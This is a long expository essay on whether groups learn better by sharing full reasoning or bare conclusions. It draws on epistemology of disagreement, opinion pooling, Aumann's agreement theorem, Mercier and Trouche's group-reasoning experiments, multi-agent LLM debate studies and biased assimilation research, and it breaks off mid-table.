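# Does Sharing Full Reasoning Help or Hinder Collective Learning?

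## What can be shared, and what counts as learning

People who disagree about a question of fact can share only their conclusions or also the reasoning behind them. Engineers who set several AI models to work on one problem face the same choice. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked which arrangement helps a group learn more, and their answers conflict. On one view, reasons contain evidence that bare conclusions omit, so a group that withholds them loses information. On another, people who read opposing reasons mostly learn to rebut them and don't change their minds, because they judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence (psychologists call this biased assimilation). On a third view, reasons do change people's minds, and the danger is that members who absorb the same reasoning will go wrong on the same questions, so their errors will no longer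 cancel out when the group votes or averages.

Some of this conflict comes from using the words "sharing" and "learning" loosely. Both can cover many things, as even a restaurant bill shows.

### From a bare answer to full reasoning

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, call them Nora and Tess, work out each person's share in their heads. Nora gets $43 and Tess gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when their answers differed, each was right about as often as the other.

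Suppose Nora hears only Tess's number. She learns that at least one of them has made a mistake, and since their track records are equal, she has no reason to assume it was Tess. Christensen thinks she should now find $43 and $45 about equally likely. Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* explains with an example why an answer without its reasoning can matter this much. A detective has strong evidence against one suspect, then learns that an equally good colleague has comparable evidence against another. She hasn't seen that evidence, but knowing that it exists is itself evidence, so she should suspend judgment. Nora still can't find the mistake from Tess's number alone.

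A confidence level adds something. If Tess says she is only half sure, Nora can lean toward her own $43. How far people should lean is partly a mathematical question. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, take a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win, and who then comes across a columnist, just as competent and well informed, who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%. Multiplying the two opinions gives a good deal more:

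(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Pettigrew and Weisberg's argument for multiplying concerns order. A reader who consults two columnists on two different races should presumably end up with the same beliefs whichever she reads first. They prove that only multiplication guarantees this, among rules that treat both parties alike, have no sudden jumps, give a result that rises with the reader's own starting confidence, and leave two people at 50% when both begin there. The proof also assumes that the reader adjusts her other beliefs by a standard method, Jeffrey conditionalization. Multiplying can also give a result more extreme than either person's starting confidence. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) discuss two doctors who separately work out a drug dosage and are 97% and 96% confident in the same figure. Averaging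 would make the more confident doctor less sure, but surely both should become more sure. Multiplying puts them at about 99.9%.

Multiplying is valid only if the other person's opinion rests on separate evidence, and nobody can tell that from a percentage. If the reader and the columnist both took their figures from one poll, multiplying counts the poll twice.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, work out when a stated opinion can replace the evidence behind it. Suppose two friends each toss the same coin, of unknown bias, 20 times in private. Each began with no preference among the possible biases, and each now reports a full probability distribution over them. Multiplying the two distributions gives the same opinion they would have formed by looking at all 40 tosses together. But if each friend sees 15 heads and reports only the chance of heads on the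 next toss, about 73%, combining those two figures in the same way gives 88%, while the 40 tosses together support only 74%. The shorter report leaves out how many tosses it is based on, which the listener needs to know.

A summary of reasons helps most when people hold different facts. In Feldman's example, Early and Late both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. Late can report this in one sentence at breakfast, which should end their disagreement. A summary is useless in the restaurant case, because "I added the tip and divided by five" describes both calculations.

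In that case, Nora and Tess need to see every step of the reasoning to find the slip. Suppose the bill was $179. Nora's working shows a tip of $35.80 and a total of $214.80, a fifth of which is $42.96. Tess's shows a tip of $44.75, which is a quarter of the bill instead of a fifth. Once they both look at that line, the matter is settled. Researchers call a problem demonstrable when people can recognise the correct solution once someone explains it, and mental arithmetic problems are among the most demonstrable.

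Many disagreements survive a full exchange of reasoning. Christensen also describes two doctors considering two possible diagnoses for one patient. After discussing the case as thoroughly as they can, they discover that they disagree because one is more impressed by how well a theory fits the data and the other by how simple it is. One gives the simpler theory a probability of 65%, and the other gives it 35%. Christensen thinks each doctor must then either judge the other's weighting mistaken or move toward the other's view. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once someone has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence and arguments, an equal's disagreement alone is no reason to change their mind. Some reasoning also cannot be put into words. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of the chicken-sexers of philosophical lore, who reliably tell male chicks from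 female ones but cannot say how.

Designers of AI systems choose among the same options. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. In one prompt from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each agent receives the others' answers, confidence scores and reasoning from the previous round, and has to say whether it keeps or changes its own answer.

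### Four outcomes

After an exchange, people may understand the other side better, argue better for their own, change their minds, or become more accurate. Observers can easily mistake one of these for a sign of the rest.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a separate test for understanding, which LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question everyone for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) turned this into a measurement. People write arguments for the side they oppose, and they pass if that side agrees with those arguments at least as much as with arguments from its own members. Brand and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure what the writer believes. Caplan could fool every reader without changing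 his politics, getting better at defending them, or coming closer to the truth.

People can also get better at arguing without gaining anything else. A candidate for parliament hears the same objection to her policy at every door, and by the tenth she has found a reply that ends the conversation. She still could not state the objection in a way the voters would accept as their own. She is as sure of the policy as before, and it is no more likely to work.

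An update is a change in a belief, or in someone's confidence in it, after new information. Nora makes one when she hears "$45" and drops from near-certainty in $43 to an even split. On Christensen's view, she has responded well. But she has also moved away from the right answer, without learning how Tess reached hers or gaining a better argument for her own. Updating this way should still make her more accurate over many dinners.

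Full reasoning can also lead people toward error, and it can lead them further. In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and finding it so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive and could not all be true.

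Alexander concluded that in ancient history he should stop updating on arguments altogether. The reasoning is sound if his premise is. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after hearing an argument equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

probability of so convincing an argument if the claim is true / probability of so convincing an argument if it is false

If false arguments in some field sound as good to a reader as true ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Christensen gives a more everyday example of justifiably refusing to change one's mind. A friend thinks it fairly likely that Christensen had cereal for breakfast, but Christensen vividly remembers having bacon and eggs, which is evidence the friend lacks.

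A good reasoner should sometimes even respond to arguments by moving away from the speaker's position. *Biased information as anti-information* models arguments as data points, some of which a partisan source has held back. A reader who knows about this filtering and finds the shared arguments weak can reasonably infer that the withheld ones were worse. So entrenchment, which means holding a position at least as firmly after meeting arguments against it, does not prove bias. Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that the perceived trustworthiness of a source may matter more to persuasion than the quality of the argument. This need not be a failing, since a reader who cannot judge the arguments may have little else to go on.

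A person can't become more accurate about a question without some change of belief, but that change doesn't require any grasp of reasons. Early may trust Late's bare "no rain", leave the umbrella at home and stay dry. A group's combined answer can also improve without any member changing their mind. If two people guess that a 100-kilogram pig weighs 90 and 110 kilograms, their average is exactly right. Convergence, a narrowing of the distance between positions, doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, since Nora and Tess could converge on $45.

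### The members and the vote

The pig example shows that the accuracy of a group's members and the accuracy of its combined answer are different things. Easwaran and colleagues distinguish updating, in which one person revises an opinion after hearing others, from aggregation, in which someone finds a single opinion to represent the group. Collective learning is a gain in accuracy that comes from members' interaction. It can occur in the members' own opinions or in the combined answer, and a gain in one may not bring a gain in the other.

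When three people settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, one person's switch changes the group's answer only if it changes which side has the majority. If two are already right and persuade the third, the share of members who are right rises from two-thirds to all, but the vote would have been right anyway. If all three are wrong and one switches to the right answer, that member has learned something, but the vote is still wrong.

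Now let each of the three be right 60% of the time, with full independence, so that one member's errors have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If the three members then talk, each one's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but they also come to share one line of thought and always give the same answer. The majority is therefore also right 65% of the time, up from 64.8% before they talked. If talking had raised each member's accuracy only to 63%, the majority vote would have become less accurate.

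Members of real groups rarely all reach identical answers, so this is the extreme case. In general, communication can make individuals more accurate while making their opinions less diverse, and the vote improves or suffers depending on which effect is larger. Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) describe this relation in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, building on Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem.

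### What a fair test needs

If participants in a study read one another's full reasoning and their answers improve, the reasoning may not have caused the improvement. They may have noticed which answer was popular and adopted it, or they may have just thought again and would have done as well alone.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used a design that can tell these apart. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first answer multiple-choice questions independently. When they disagree on a question, each copy answers it again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its first answer. In the reflection control, it reconsiders without seeing anything from its peers. In answer-only sharing, it sees the peers' answers but not their reasoning. In the third condition, it sees both.

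Comparing answer-only sharing with the reflection control shows the effect of learning what others think. Comparing full reasoning with answer-only sharing shows what the reasons add, although this difference may partly reflect the longer text. Hahn and colleagues use a similar method in computer simulations of voters, where every agent in the network has a "shadow" that receives the same information from the world but never communicates with anyone.

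The questions also need known correct answers. Without them, a researcher can count how many participants changed their answers, and whose answers they moved toward, but cannot tell whether the changes were improvements. Known answers also let a researcher score each member and the majority vote separately, as Hao and colleagues do.

Many well-known studies lack at least one of these three things. Hao and colleagues observe that researchers often judge debate among language models by how many answers change and how far they converge, and that some studies count any move toward a peer as conformity without checking what the model would have answered alone. Research on political and moral argument tends to lack a correct answer to check against. Brand and colleagues chose veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, which suit a measure of understanding. But there is no answer key for whether to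 be vegan, so a study of that argument can show who understood whom, and perhaps who changed their position, but not whether anyone moved closer to a correct answer.

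## The case for sharing: reasons carry evidence and can be checked

A person who hears the reasons for a position can learn which facts it is based on and may notice a mistake in it. Economists have mostly studied how facts pass between people, and psychologists how people catch mistakes. The economists' work starts from a theorem that seems to make sharing reasons unnecessary.

### When exchanging probabilities is enough

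*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people with the same priors, meaning the probabilities they would give before learning anything private. They then learn different things and update their probabilities for some event. Aumann proved that if the new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, requiring that both people know the two numbers, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. In Aumann's view, two people meet this condition if they tell each other their numbers and trust each other.

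The proof is short. Sort all the ways the world might be into boxes, so that the first person can't tell apart the possibilities inside any one box. The second person has a different set of boxes. What the two know in common picks out a region that consists of whole boxes for both of them. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is q₁, she must give q₁ in every one of her boxes in that region. For each box, then:

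P(event and box) = q₁ × P(box)

Adding these up over all her boxes gives P(event and region) = q₁ × P(region), so q₁ is the probability of the event given the region. Adding up over the second person's boxes gives the same result for q₂, so the two numbers are equal.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, conclude that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. If so, people lose little by sharing only their answers. An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how much people can learn from a bare number. A parcel arrived on one of four equally likely days, Monday to Thursday, and the question is whether it came on either Monday or Thursday. Ann knows only whether it came in the first two days or the last two. Ben knows only whether it came on Thursday. In fact it came on Monday.

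Ann says 1/2. Ben, who has ruled out only Thursday, says 1/3. Ann says 1/2 again. If she had known that the parcel came on Wednesday or Thursday, she would have concluded from Ben's 1/3 that it came on Wednesday and dropped to zero. Because she stayed at 1/2, Ben can infer that it came on Monday or Tuesday, and he moves to 1/2. They now agree without either of them having mentioned a day.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that exchanges like this always end in agreement if the two people have the same priors and each can distinguish only finitely many situations. But for any n, they could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) showed in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of stated probabilities could open a rational exchange, unless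 someone in it disagrees with a person who has just claimed certainty. In one of their examples, two people each say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. So someone who reads a transcript of two people repeating themselves can't conclude that they have stopped listening.

Two people can agree, however, without knowing everything they could work out from their combined evidence. Suppose each sees a different one of two fair coins, and they must judge whether the coins match. Whether the first person sees heads or tails, the other coin matches with probability 1/2, so she says 1/2. The second person does the same. They agree from the start, and the agreement is common knowledge, but exchanging probabilities teaches them nothing, because each would have said 1/2 whatever the coin showed. If one of them instead says "mine is heads", the other knows whether the coins match.

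Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that exchanging probabilities can lead to a different answer from pooling the information itself. They also proved that such cases are rare. In the two-coin case, both methods give the same answer if the coins are slightly bent. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, someone who sees heads says 51% and someone who sees tails says 49%, so the number reveals which side they saw. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with slightly unfair dice.

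That escape works only if people state their probabilities exactly and listeners can infer the evidence behind them. Rounding 51% to "about half" brings back the problem in the fair-coin example. The reviewer of *We Can't Disagree Forever* expects to get stuck on the inference: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies … umm … I got nothing". The reviewer concludes that, for human beings, sharing observations and analysis is key to reaching agreement.

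Aumann was cautious about applying the theorem to real disputes. He noted that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily about probabilities. They may have started with different priors, or each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning, such as the biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had recently described. Sharing only a probability can't settle that suspicion, because it doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

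### When reasons add to reported beliefs

Two people can also fail to learn from each other's numbers because they don't know how much of their evidence they share. The review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* also gives an example of this. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads.

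If they tell each other only that they are 90% confident, both should move to about 94%. They can't go higher, because there is an even chance that they saw the same flip. If they also say which flips they saw, they will move to about 99% if the flips were different and stay at 90% if they were the same. So 94% is the best estimate they can reach by sharing numbers alone, but it is always too high or too low for the evidence they have.

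*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents a general model of this problem. Each expert has small pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also hold. The expert's stated belief is the sum of these pieces, and a rationale is the list of them. Experts report in sequence, and each can read all the earlier reports. If those reports contain only beliefs, the reader sees totals that mix in pieces several experts hold. If they contain rationales, the reader can pick out what is new in each report and count every piece once.

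The gain depends on the overlap. Let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common, and suppose the reader knows ρ. When N experts report only beliefs, their reports together are worth as much as this number of experts with entirely separate evidence:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten experts and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand experts would give just under two. The reader knows the totals overlap but can't subtract the common part, because no single total shows how large it is.

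Now suppose the ten experts give rationales. If the overlap is all one thing, such as a market report that everyone has read, and the other half of each expert's evidence is private, the reader counts the report once and adds ten private halves, which makes 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 experts' worth. This is the most favourable pattern. The gain shrinks if the overlaps are patchier, so that each new expert's private evidence increasingly repeats what an earlier expert has reported. In the least favourable pattern that Srinivasan and colleagues analyse, ten experts with rationales are worth almost exactly two. Bare beliefs would approach the same limit more slowly.

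Rationales add nothing when ρ is 0 or 1. At 0, the experts have no evidence in common, so the reader can add up their reports. At 1, they all have the same evidence, so one report is enough. Between these values, rationales help the reader spot overlaps, but only if at least two experts list their pieces of evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues mainly want to solve the incentive problem this creates. Experts report to a supervisor who has no evidence of her own and will adopt a trustworthy expert's latest belief with or without reasons. Because writing a rationale takes effort, an expert whose pay depends on improving the supervisor's forecast does best to send a number without an explanation, which leaves later experts worse off. They propose that the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. An expert could still submit a false rationale that fits the stated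 belief, so they suggest also paying experts for how well later forecasts turn out, which only a true rationale helps.

*Tell Me Why* is purely theoretical. It gives a precise reason why explanations should help even people who never make mistakes, and it probably understates the value of explanations, because real people do make mistakes. In the restaurant case, Nora and Tess had exactly the same evidence, so ρ was 1 and the model would predict no benefit from sharing their working, but they needed to share it to find the arithmetic slip.

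### Checking other people's arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), offer a theory of how people catch such slips. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others and is poorly suited to solitary thought. On their argumentative theory, people are biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, looking for support for what they already think and stopping when they find some. They are more demanding when they evaluate someone else's argument, and can tell good arguments from bad ones reasonably well, at least when they want the right answer.

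If this is right, a lone thinker will tend to pile up reasons for a first guess and grow more confident in it. In a group whose members start from different guesses, the same bias divides the work, because each member looks for reasons for their own guess and the others check them.

Groups do much better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave people the Wason selection task, which asks which cards one must turn over to test a rule. Between 70% and 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. This doesn't prove that arguments caused the improvement, because the people with the right answer may also have been the most confident, and the rest may have deferred to them. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found evidence of such deference in a 1997 experiment with easy mathematics problems. Of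 the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong, seven settled on the wrong answer.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, they removed confidence from the exchange and had 42 students in Paris solve three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

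After answering, each student read one printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases like "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer switched on 18 of the 40 occasions when they read an argument for the right one. Students with a right answer never switched, though they read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions.

A second experiment used a harder puzzle and a larger online sample. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because Linda's status is unknown. Of the 166 people who gave this usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of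 those could then explain the right answer properly. None of the 19 who had it right changed their answer. Among people who had it wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference well within chance.

To test whether readers just liked the sound of a clever argument, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which can't be determined. They showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had started with the right answer was persuaded by it. This control is the strongest evidence in the paper that people were following the logic.

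In the next experiments, people could talk, so they could again convey how confident they were. Swiss students worked on the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted it, even though the most confident member in four of them had a wrong answer. In five groups, a single member persuaded the others, who had all disagreed.

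Afterwards everyone worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original, and the other looked similar but had the opposite answer, so nobody could solve both by always saying "yes". 39% solved both. That is lower than the 63%, so some people had accepted the answer without being able to use the reasoning again. But it is well above the 22% who had solved the first puzzle unaided, so understanding also improved, though less than accuracy did.

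### How far a good argument travels

One person can talk to everybody in a group of four, but in a larger group the right answer can spread only if people who have just learned it can persuade others in turn. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone worked alone for about five minutes on the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. In half of the groups, students then discussed the problems with the people sitting around them. In the other half, they could look at their neighbours' answers but had to stay silent.

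This comes close to a direct test of full reasoning against answer-only sharing. In the discussion groups, right answers spread rapidly, even where only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had started with them. In the silent groups, students who saw the answers improved no faster than when working alone. The discussion groups had more than a one-way exchange of reasons, because people could ask questions and challenge each other on weak points.

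Claidière and colleagues tested whether a written argument is enough by running a chain of eight generations online with 423 people. Each participant answered the Linda puzzle, read an argument from the previous generation, and wrote one for the next. The arguments in the eighth generation were as persuasive as those in the first, although stories and other material usually decay when people pass them along like this. Participants rebuilt the arguments rather than copying them word for word, sometimes at greater length than the version they had read.

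A follow-up with 295 people shows the rebuilding more clearly. Some read only a fragment of an argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status doesn't matter. The fragment persuaded 22% of those who had been wrong, while a complete argument persuaded 50%. But of the 26 people the fragment persuaded, 18 then wrote out a complete argument of their own. A hint can be enough for someone who is close to seeing the point, but a complete argument persuades more people.

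The chain experiment had some help. At each generation, the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments, whereas in ordinary life bad arguments circulate too. Their own simulation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of people find the right answer alone, that everyone else hears one argument at random from the previous generation, and that a correct argument persuades half of those who hear it. The share p of people with the right answer then settles where:

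p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p

This gives about 18%. If everyone hears three arguments instead of one, the figure settles at around half. People need repeated chances to hear a good argument, which a discussion provides and a single exchange doesn't.

Claidière and colleagues also compared how well arguments, the number of people who favor an answer, and the word of an authority change minds. All participants in these tests did the Linda puzzle online, and the table covers those who first gave the usual wrong answer.

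| What participants saw | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the wrong answer | 0% |
| A majority for the right answer, plus an argument for each side | 62% |
| A majority for the wrong answer, plus an argument for each side | 47% |
| The experimenters stated the right answer | 39% |
| The experimenters stated the right answer and gave the argument | 78% |

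The gap between 62% and 47% may be due to chance. The experimenters' word alone persuaded 22 people, but only seven of them could say why the answer was right. Others made up incorrect explanations. When the researchers showed a sample of these to 35 new participants who had the puzzle wrong, only one came to understand it. A bare answer from a trusted source can make the people who receive it more accurate, but the improvement doesn't spread to others.

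*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) reports the largest test, which involved 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns. They took part in 33 groups averaging about 60 people. Participants thought about one problem in silence for five minutes and then talked to their neighbours, writing down an answer every minute. Right answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda puzzle and from 41% to 91% on the bat-and-ball problem, which was reworded to be about a baguette and a sweet.

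The groups' combined answers improved too. Before discussion, the majority was right in two of the 13 groups that had one of these problems. Afterwards it was right in all 13. Most members were making the same mistake before the discussion, so there was little useful diversity to lose, and the worry that talk makes a vote less reliable by reducing independence has little force here.

Other groups had to estimate how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73) or how many goals were scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145). Although nobody can work out these numbers from the question, discussion made individuals more accurate. The typical error fell from 55 to 48 on the lifts and from 96 to 52 on the goals. Most people had guessed far too few lifts, and discussion raised their guesses, which improved the average in all six groups. On the goals, discussion mainly moved extreme guesses,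 both high and low, toward the middle. This helped the people who had made them, but the group average improved in two groups and got worse in the other two.

On the goals question, people in the estimation groups ended up about 36 goals closer to the truth on average but hardly any closer to their group's original average, so they weren't just moving toward the middle. Mercier and Claidière take this as a sign that arguments persuaded them. They may be right, but people heard their neighbours' numbers and reasons together, and no group exchanged numbers alone. Someone who guessed 1,000 goals might have come down just from hearing that everyone else had said about 150.

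### What people learn from answers alone

*Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) found that right answers can spread without reasons. The researchers ran five sessions with 20 people each, seated at separate computers, using the same three problems as Trouche and colleagues' first experiment. Each person answered every problem five times and earned money for every correct response. In one session, people worked alone throughout. In the other four, from the second attempt on, they could see the answers of their neighbours in a computer network, but not the reasons for them.

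In three of the four networks, correct answers spread and performance improved well beyond that of people who worked alone. The exception was a tightly clustered network, where correct answers may not have spread easily between clusters. But people still fell for the tempting wrong answer when they started a new problem, even on the third problem, after seeing twice that their first thought was wrong. Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias".

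Answers spread here but not in Claidière and colleagues' silent groups. Payment for accuracy may partly explain the difference, since it gave people a reason to reconsider an answer that differed from their own. The type of problem may also matter. Someone who sees "5 cents" can check it by adding $0.05 and $1.05, so the answer alone can help persuade a motivated reader. A "yes" on the Linda puzzle can't be checked this way, and on that puzzle a majority of 45 to 5 persuaded nobody.

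Rahwan and colleagues didn't test networks in which people shared reasons, so their results can't show that reasons would have done better on the next problem. Their test was also harder than the one the Swiss students faced, because its problems had nothing in common except that the obvious answer was wrong, while the students' new puzzles had the same logic as the earlier ones.

Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, looked more closely at what people understand after seeing other people's solutions. Players had to open a series of virtual safes by putting four keys into four slots. A hidden rule determined which of the 24 possible orders worked. Some people played alone for 40 rounds. Others played in groups of four. For the first 30 rounds, whenever one member opened a safe, the others saw the winning order. Group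 members could not explain anything to each other at any point.

By round 30 with an easy rule, group players had an estimated 99% chance of opening a safe, compared with 34% for solo players. After losing access to the shared solutions, the group players fell to 57% by the last round, not reliably better than the solo players' 42%. The group players had been learning less from each success. After four successful openings, a solo player had an 87% chance of having worked out the rule, compared with 16% for a group player who was still searching.

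When the rule was harder, only three of the 40 solo players found it, compared with about a third of the group players. Most solo players never stumbled on enough successes to see a pattern. In the groups, one member's lucky guess gave everyone an example to study, and every player who was first in a group to find the rule had already seen other members' solutions. Answers can therefore lead to understanding when they supply examples that people could not have found themselves, although most players who saw many answers still just copied them.

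### Problems without an easy demonstration

The two arguments for sharing reasons have different limits. The first, that reasons carry evidence, applies whenever people hold different facts, even on questions about the future that nobody can yet settle. It depends on people reporting those facts honestly and drawing the right conclusions from them. The second, that reasons can be checked, depends on people recognising a good argument, and the evidence that they can comes mostly from problems whose answers can be shown to be correct.

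Trouche and colleagues chose such problems because arguments were most likely to beat confidence on them, and they say that success on them would not carry over to less clear-cut questions. People also had little at stake in these puzzles, since they could give up the answer "10 cents" without losing friends or having to rethink anything else.

Even when a problem has a provable answer, the right answer sometimes fails to win. In their last experiment, 151 French ten-year-olds worked on three arithmetic problems. On two of these, the right answer won in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had it. The third problem, about a stamp collector's profits over several transactions, needs only addition and subtraction, but the right answer won in only eight of 13 groups. In four groups, the children with the right answer were less confident, on average, than those with a rival answer, and only one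 of these groups settled on the right answer. The children who had solved the problem gave sound reasons, but their groups often chose the wrong answer of someone more confident.

Some people never present their argument. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found in 2013 that when only one member of a group had the right answer and was unsure of it, that member often kept quiet. Requiring everyone to write down a rationale before reading the others' would prevent this, so it is a weakness of open discussion more than of sharing reasons.

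A wrong intuition that most of a group shares is therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect, as long as at least one member doesn't share it. Nearly every group in these studies began with a confident majority in the wrong. Discussion helps less when nobody starts with the right answer. One of Claidière and colleagues' discussion groups started that way, and it still had no right answers at the end. Among the Swiss students, 11 groups began without a correct member, and three of them found the answer through discussion. So discussion can occasionally produce a new insight, but mostly it spreads insights that someone already has. When no member has the answer, a group might do better to add a member, or to give its members more time to think alone, than to exchange more reasons.

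Sharing reasoning can also make a group less accurate when the better-sounding arguments favour the wrong answer. In 1993 Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave schoolchildren a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation, a distinction the children had presumably never met. After discussion, more of them were wrong than before. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who gave the wrong answer may have better understood the physics they did know, and that their classmates may have found their arguments quite sensible.

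## The case that opposing arguments strengthen a reader's defences

People in the puzzle experiments lost little by changing their answer from "10 cents" to "5 cents". Someone with a settled view on the death penalty has more to lose, and many psychologists expect her to respond differently to opposing reasons. They think that when she reads a detailed argument against her view, she looks for its weak points and thinks up replies, which leaves her better prepared for the next such argument and no closer to changing her mind. If this is what usually happens, people who already disagree will learn little about the question from each other's full reasoning.

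On this account, readers get better at defending their views and don't revise them, but evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the other.

### From reading to rebuttal

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) describes how people evaluate arguments that conflict with their beliefs. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that states should abolish it because courts may condemn innocent people. Some of her beliefs about the death penalty come to mind automatically. Because the argument conflicts with them, she deliberately searches her memory for material against it. She might recall that death sentences go through many appeals, which weakens the premise, or that executions are supposed to deter murderers, which counts against the conclusion. She combines these objections with anything else she thinks about the argument and judges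 it weak.

If the argument had supported her view, she would have judged it without searching for ways to undermine it. Edwards and Smith call this extra effort against unwelcome arguments a disconfirmation bias. Their model assumes only that she is thorough with arguments she disagrees with and casual with the rest. She may also want to protect her view, but the model doesn't require it.

In two experiments, Edwards and Smith found that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, produced more refutations of them and rated them weaker. In the first, 54 students read 14 one-premise arguments on seven issues at their own pace and later listed what came to mind. Edwards and Smith had predicted that unwelcome arguments would prompt more thoughts and take more time. A simpler explanation is that people remember more material on their own side, so whatever comes to mind favours it, but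 then they should have about as many thoughts about welcome arguments as about unwelcome ones.

Under the model, full reasoning might persuade less than a bare conclusion because every premise a writer spells out gives the reader something else to attack. The best-known experiment in this field contains some evidence on this.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested whether people on opposite sides would draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

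Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 on average and the other study −1.8, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters said they favoured capital punishment more than before, and opponents said they favoured it less.

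For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result, then read about the method, criticisms of it and replies to the criticisms. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reprint the figures for each stage in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). Positive numbers mean that students reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment.

| What students had just read | Change reported by supporters | Change reported by opponents |
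|---|---|---|
| Result: the death penalty deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Details and criticisms of that study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Result: the death penalty doesn't deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms of that study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

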